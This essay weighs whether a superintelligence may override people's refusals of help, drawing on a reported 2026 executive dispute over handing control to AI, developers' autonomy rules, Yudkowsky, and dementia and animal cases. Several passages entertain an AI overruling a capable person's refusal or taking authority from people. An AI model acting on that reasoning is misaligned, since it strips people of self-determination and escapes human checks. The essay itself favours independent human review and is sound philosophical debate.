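How far to change the world everyone shares is a political question, and in November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued in public over who should answer such questions. In *Scoop*, an Axios article of 25 November, Madison Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. According to Mills, Amodei and others reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases, prevent disasters and keep people from harming themselves better than any human can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

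Rival executives had already begun to object. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Amodei answered the report the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its story.

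Amodei and Altman disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about letting AI govern, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*. Amodei distinguished this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said his view on that was mixed. The original report relies on unnamed sources and does not give the number of employees who hold the view. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that they don't always think it is good.

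Most of this dispute concerns government. Governments make rules that bind everyone, including people who voted against them, and a speed limit doesn't require each driver's consent. Doctors ask for a patient's consent because they treat one person at a time, for that person's own good. A superintelligence could do either job without the other. It could set hospital budgets without treating patients, or treat willing patients under laws written by humans.

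The supporters' favourite example, self-driving cars, blurs this distinction. They argue that once statistics show computers drive more safely, people should drive much less or not at all. But a bad driver can kill other people, so Mill's harm principle may justify stopping him from driving, whereas the man who refuses a kidney injection endangers only himself.

Amodei said in February that in "life-critical" cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That need not mean overruling patients. If a hospital lets an AI choose the dose of a drug, the AI takes over the doctor's decision, and the patient can still refuse the drug. Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

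However, treating refusers by force would combine the two jobs. A system that did so everywhere would be enforcing a health law that no legislature had passed. Someone who agrees with Amodei about self-determination therefore has a political reason to oppose such a system, as well as the objection to coercion that he gave in 2024.

### Developers' rules on autonomy

The companies' written rules favour the patient's right to refuse. Askell and colleagues want Claude to leave users free to decide matters that are theirs to decide. When a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may voice its concerns but should then do it the user's way. They also want Claude to care about a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

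OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a revision of the company's rules around five values, including human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI uses "agency" to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and uses "care" to include attention to the circumstances of everyone affected.

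An AI that followed either set of rules would presumably argue with the man about his kidneys and then accept his answer. It is less clear what it would do if respecting his choice conflicted sharply with caring for him. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Both companies also wrote their rules mainly for models that take instructions from users, but some of those most in need of help cannot instruct anyone.

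### Infants, people with dementia and animals

Yudkowsky noticed this problem in 2001. He proposed that a superintelligence should be guided by each person's volition, or will. It would fulfil people's requests, would not cause anyone involuntary pain, death or alteration, and would try to do something about such harms when it saw them. It would refuse a request to improve someone else against her will. He thought death might be bad only because people don't want to die.

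He then quoted Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which nobody can interfere with a citizen's mind without consent. A citizen who goes mad may spend tens of thousands of years in pain, too damaged to authorise help or even to choose death. The narrator calls this "an inalienable right to madness and suffering". Yudkowsky asked in brackets how the society defines consent, and whether the citizens had not seen madness coming and authorised help in advance. Similar questions arise about advance directives in medicine.

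A rule that literally requires agreement leaves anyone in that citizen's position without help. Opt-in-only help allows a proxy to agree, which covers most babies, but a newborn pulled from earthquake rubble may have no proxy. Nobody has refused anything in such a case, so the suffering is not remaining suffering in the objection's sense, and a defender of the rule cannot excuse it by appealing to respect for refusals.

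Doctors still care for these patients. They would help the newborn breathe first and look for her relatives afterwards. In England, the best interests standard covers a man with advanced dementia who has no proxy. If the hospital cannot consult any family or friends about serious treatment for him, it must normally bring in an independent advocate.

Dementia can also bring a patient's earlier and present wishes into conflict. In 1993 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagined that, while still well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she got after developing dementia. Dworkin thought that respecting her autonomy meant honouring the document. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that doctors should protect the contented woman in front of them.

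A superintelligence that could cure dementia might settle the dispute by curing Margo and then asking her. Her document would not rule out the cure, since she used it to refuse treatment for other illnesses and wrote it when nobody could cure Alzheimer's. Treatment without consent is easier to justify when it restores the patient's ability to refuse. If she had clearly refused a cure for dementia itself, the system should not cure her.

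Animals will never be able to give informed consent. Owners decide for pets and farm animals, though in England an inspector may act immediately to relieve a dog's suffering without the owner's agreement. Wild animals have no proxy, and wild birds alone number about 50 billion, roughly six for every person, according to a 2021 estimate by Corey Callaghan and colleagues.

People sometimes treat wild animals anyway. From 1978, European governments scattered bait containing rabies vaccine for foxes, mainly to protect people and livestock. The campaign spared many foxes a terrible death and probably helped their numbers grow. In 2007, Alexander Schweiger and colleagues reported that Swiss cases of a dangerous tapeworm disease, which people catch from foxes, had more than doubled after fox numbers rose. Vaccinating a continent's foxes is closer to governing than to treating a single fox, because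 it changes the lives of voles, farmers and everyone else who shares the land.

To fill the gap, a superintelligence would need a version of the best interests standard:

- It may act only if the individual cannot decide and has left no valid refusal from a time when she could.
- It should relieve something she suffers from herself, such as pain, fear or breathlessness, and should not try to improve her by someone else's idea of a good life.
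- It should treat resistance as a cost, as the judge did with B. (Zoo keepers train chimpanzees to offer an arm for injections, and a chimpanzee can pull its arm away.)
- If she may be able to decide later, it should preserve that chance and then ask her.
- Someone independent should be able to check its decisions and stop it.

Under this standard, the newborn would get oxygen but not a redesigned personality. The danger is that a superintelligence might put everyone in the newborn's category, since any human may seem as confused to it as Margo did to her doctors. The test of capacity must therefore remain the one in English law, which a person can pass no matter how much more intelligent the superintelligence is.

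### A refusal that looks worth overriding

Ruth, a hypothetical patient, is 35, has no mental illness, and has an infection that will kill her within three hours. A superintelligence offers her a harmless cure. She wants to live, but she thinks the syringe contains a tracking device. Independent chemists have tested the contents, but she says they are part of the plot. She suspects every alternative too. Thousands of people with the same belief have received the cure while unconscious, and nearly all were glad afterwards.

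Ruth has no time to reconsider, and no invention will satisfy her. Her mistake is factual. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a revision of his earlier proposal, Yudkowsky (2004) gives an argument that supports treating her. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is to take box B. By the same reasoning, Ruth's decision is to refuse the cure, but her volition is to have it. Curing her would give her what she wants most, and she could live another fifty years, free to object to the treatment.

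Yudkowsky was wary of people using such arguments on each other. He thought people were too bad at guessing what others would want, and too fond of interfering "for their own good". In his view, if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky added that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, so this does not decide Ruth's case. But he also wanted his system to be conservative about saying yes and to "listen carefully for 'no'", and Ruth said no after hearing the explanation.

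The gratitude of earlier patients is weaker evidence than it seems for letting a superintelligence act on predicted gratitude in general, because a system that can alter minds could make anyone grateful for anything. Ruth's cure leaves her mind alone, so this is a reason to fear what the system might do to others with that permission. It is little reason to withhold the cure from Ruth, who will die without it.

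The case for overriding her is therefore serious, but the superintelligence doesn't have to make the decision. A human court could hear her, question the chemists and make the order if the law allowed it. Three hours may be enough for this, since Judge Wright signed the order for Jessie Jones eighty minutes after the hospital's lawyers set out to find him.

### A rule without exceptions

Yudkowsky also argued that a mind should have rules it never breaks, because even when breaking one seems fully justified, the mind is more likely to have made an error than to have found a true exception. Suppose that overriding is right for one refusal in a thousand, and that a superintelligence correctly judges 99 per cent of the refusals it should override and 99 per cent of those it should respect. Among 100,000 refusals, it would rightly override 99 and wrongly override 999, so only about 9 per cent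 of its overrides would be correct.

People also look for ways to exploit exceptions. Askell and colleagues, who generally prefer judgement to strict rules, favour firm rules where errors would be very serious or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with a form of schizophrenia and confined them for treatment. If a superintelligence could treat people against their will, a government could have its critics treated by force just by convincing the superintelligence that they were ill.

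The arithmetic depends on the error rate. If the system wrongly overrode only one refusal in 100,000, about 99 per cent of its overrides would be right. Someone who thinks death is far worse than forced treatment might accept even the first set of odds. But outsiders would have to trust the system's accuracy, because nobody has an independent list of the refusals that should be overridden. Governments would also remain a threat, because even a system that judges accurately can be given false information.

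A stronger reply is that an absolute rule will let some people like Ruth die, and its defenders should admit this. They can reduce the number of deaths by applying the rule only to the superintelligence. Human courts would keep the powers they already have, and a doctor who can be sued would give the injection. But those powers are narrow. Most courts that have considered a capable adult's refusal in recent decades have upheld it, so a judge who followed them would probably let Ruth refuse.
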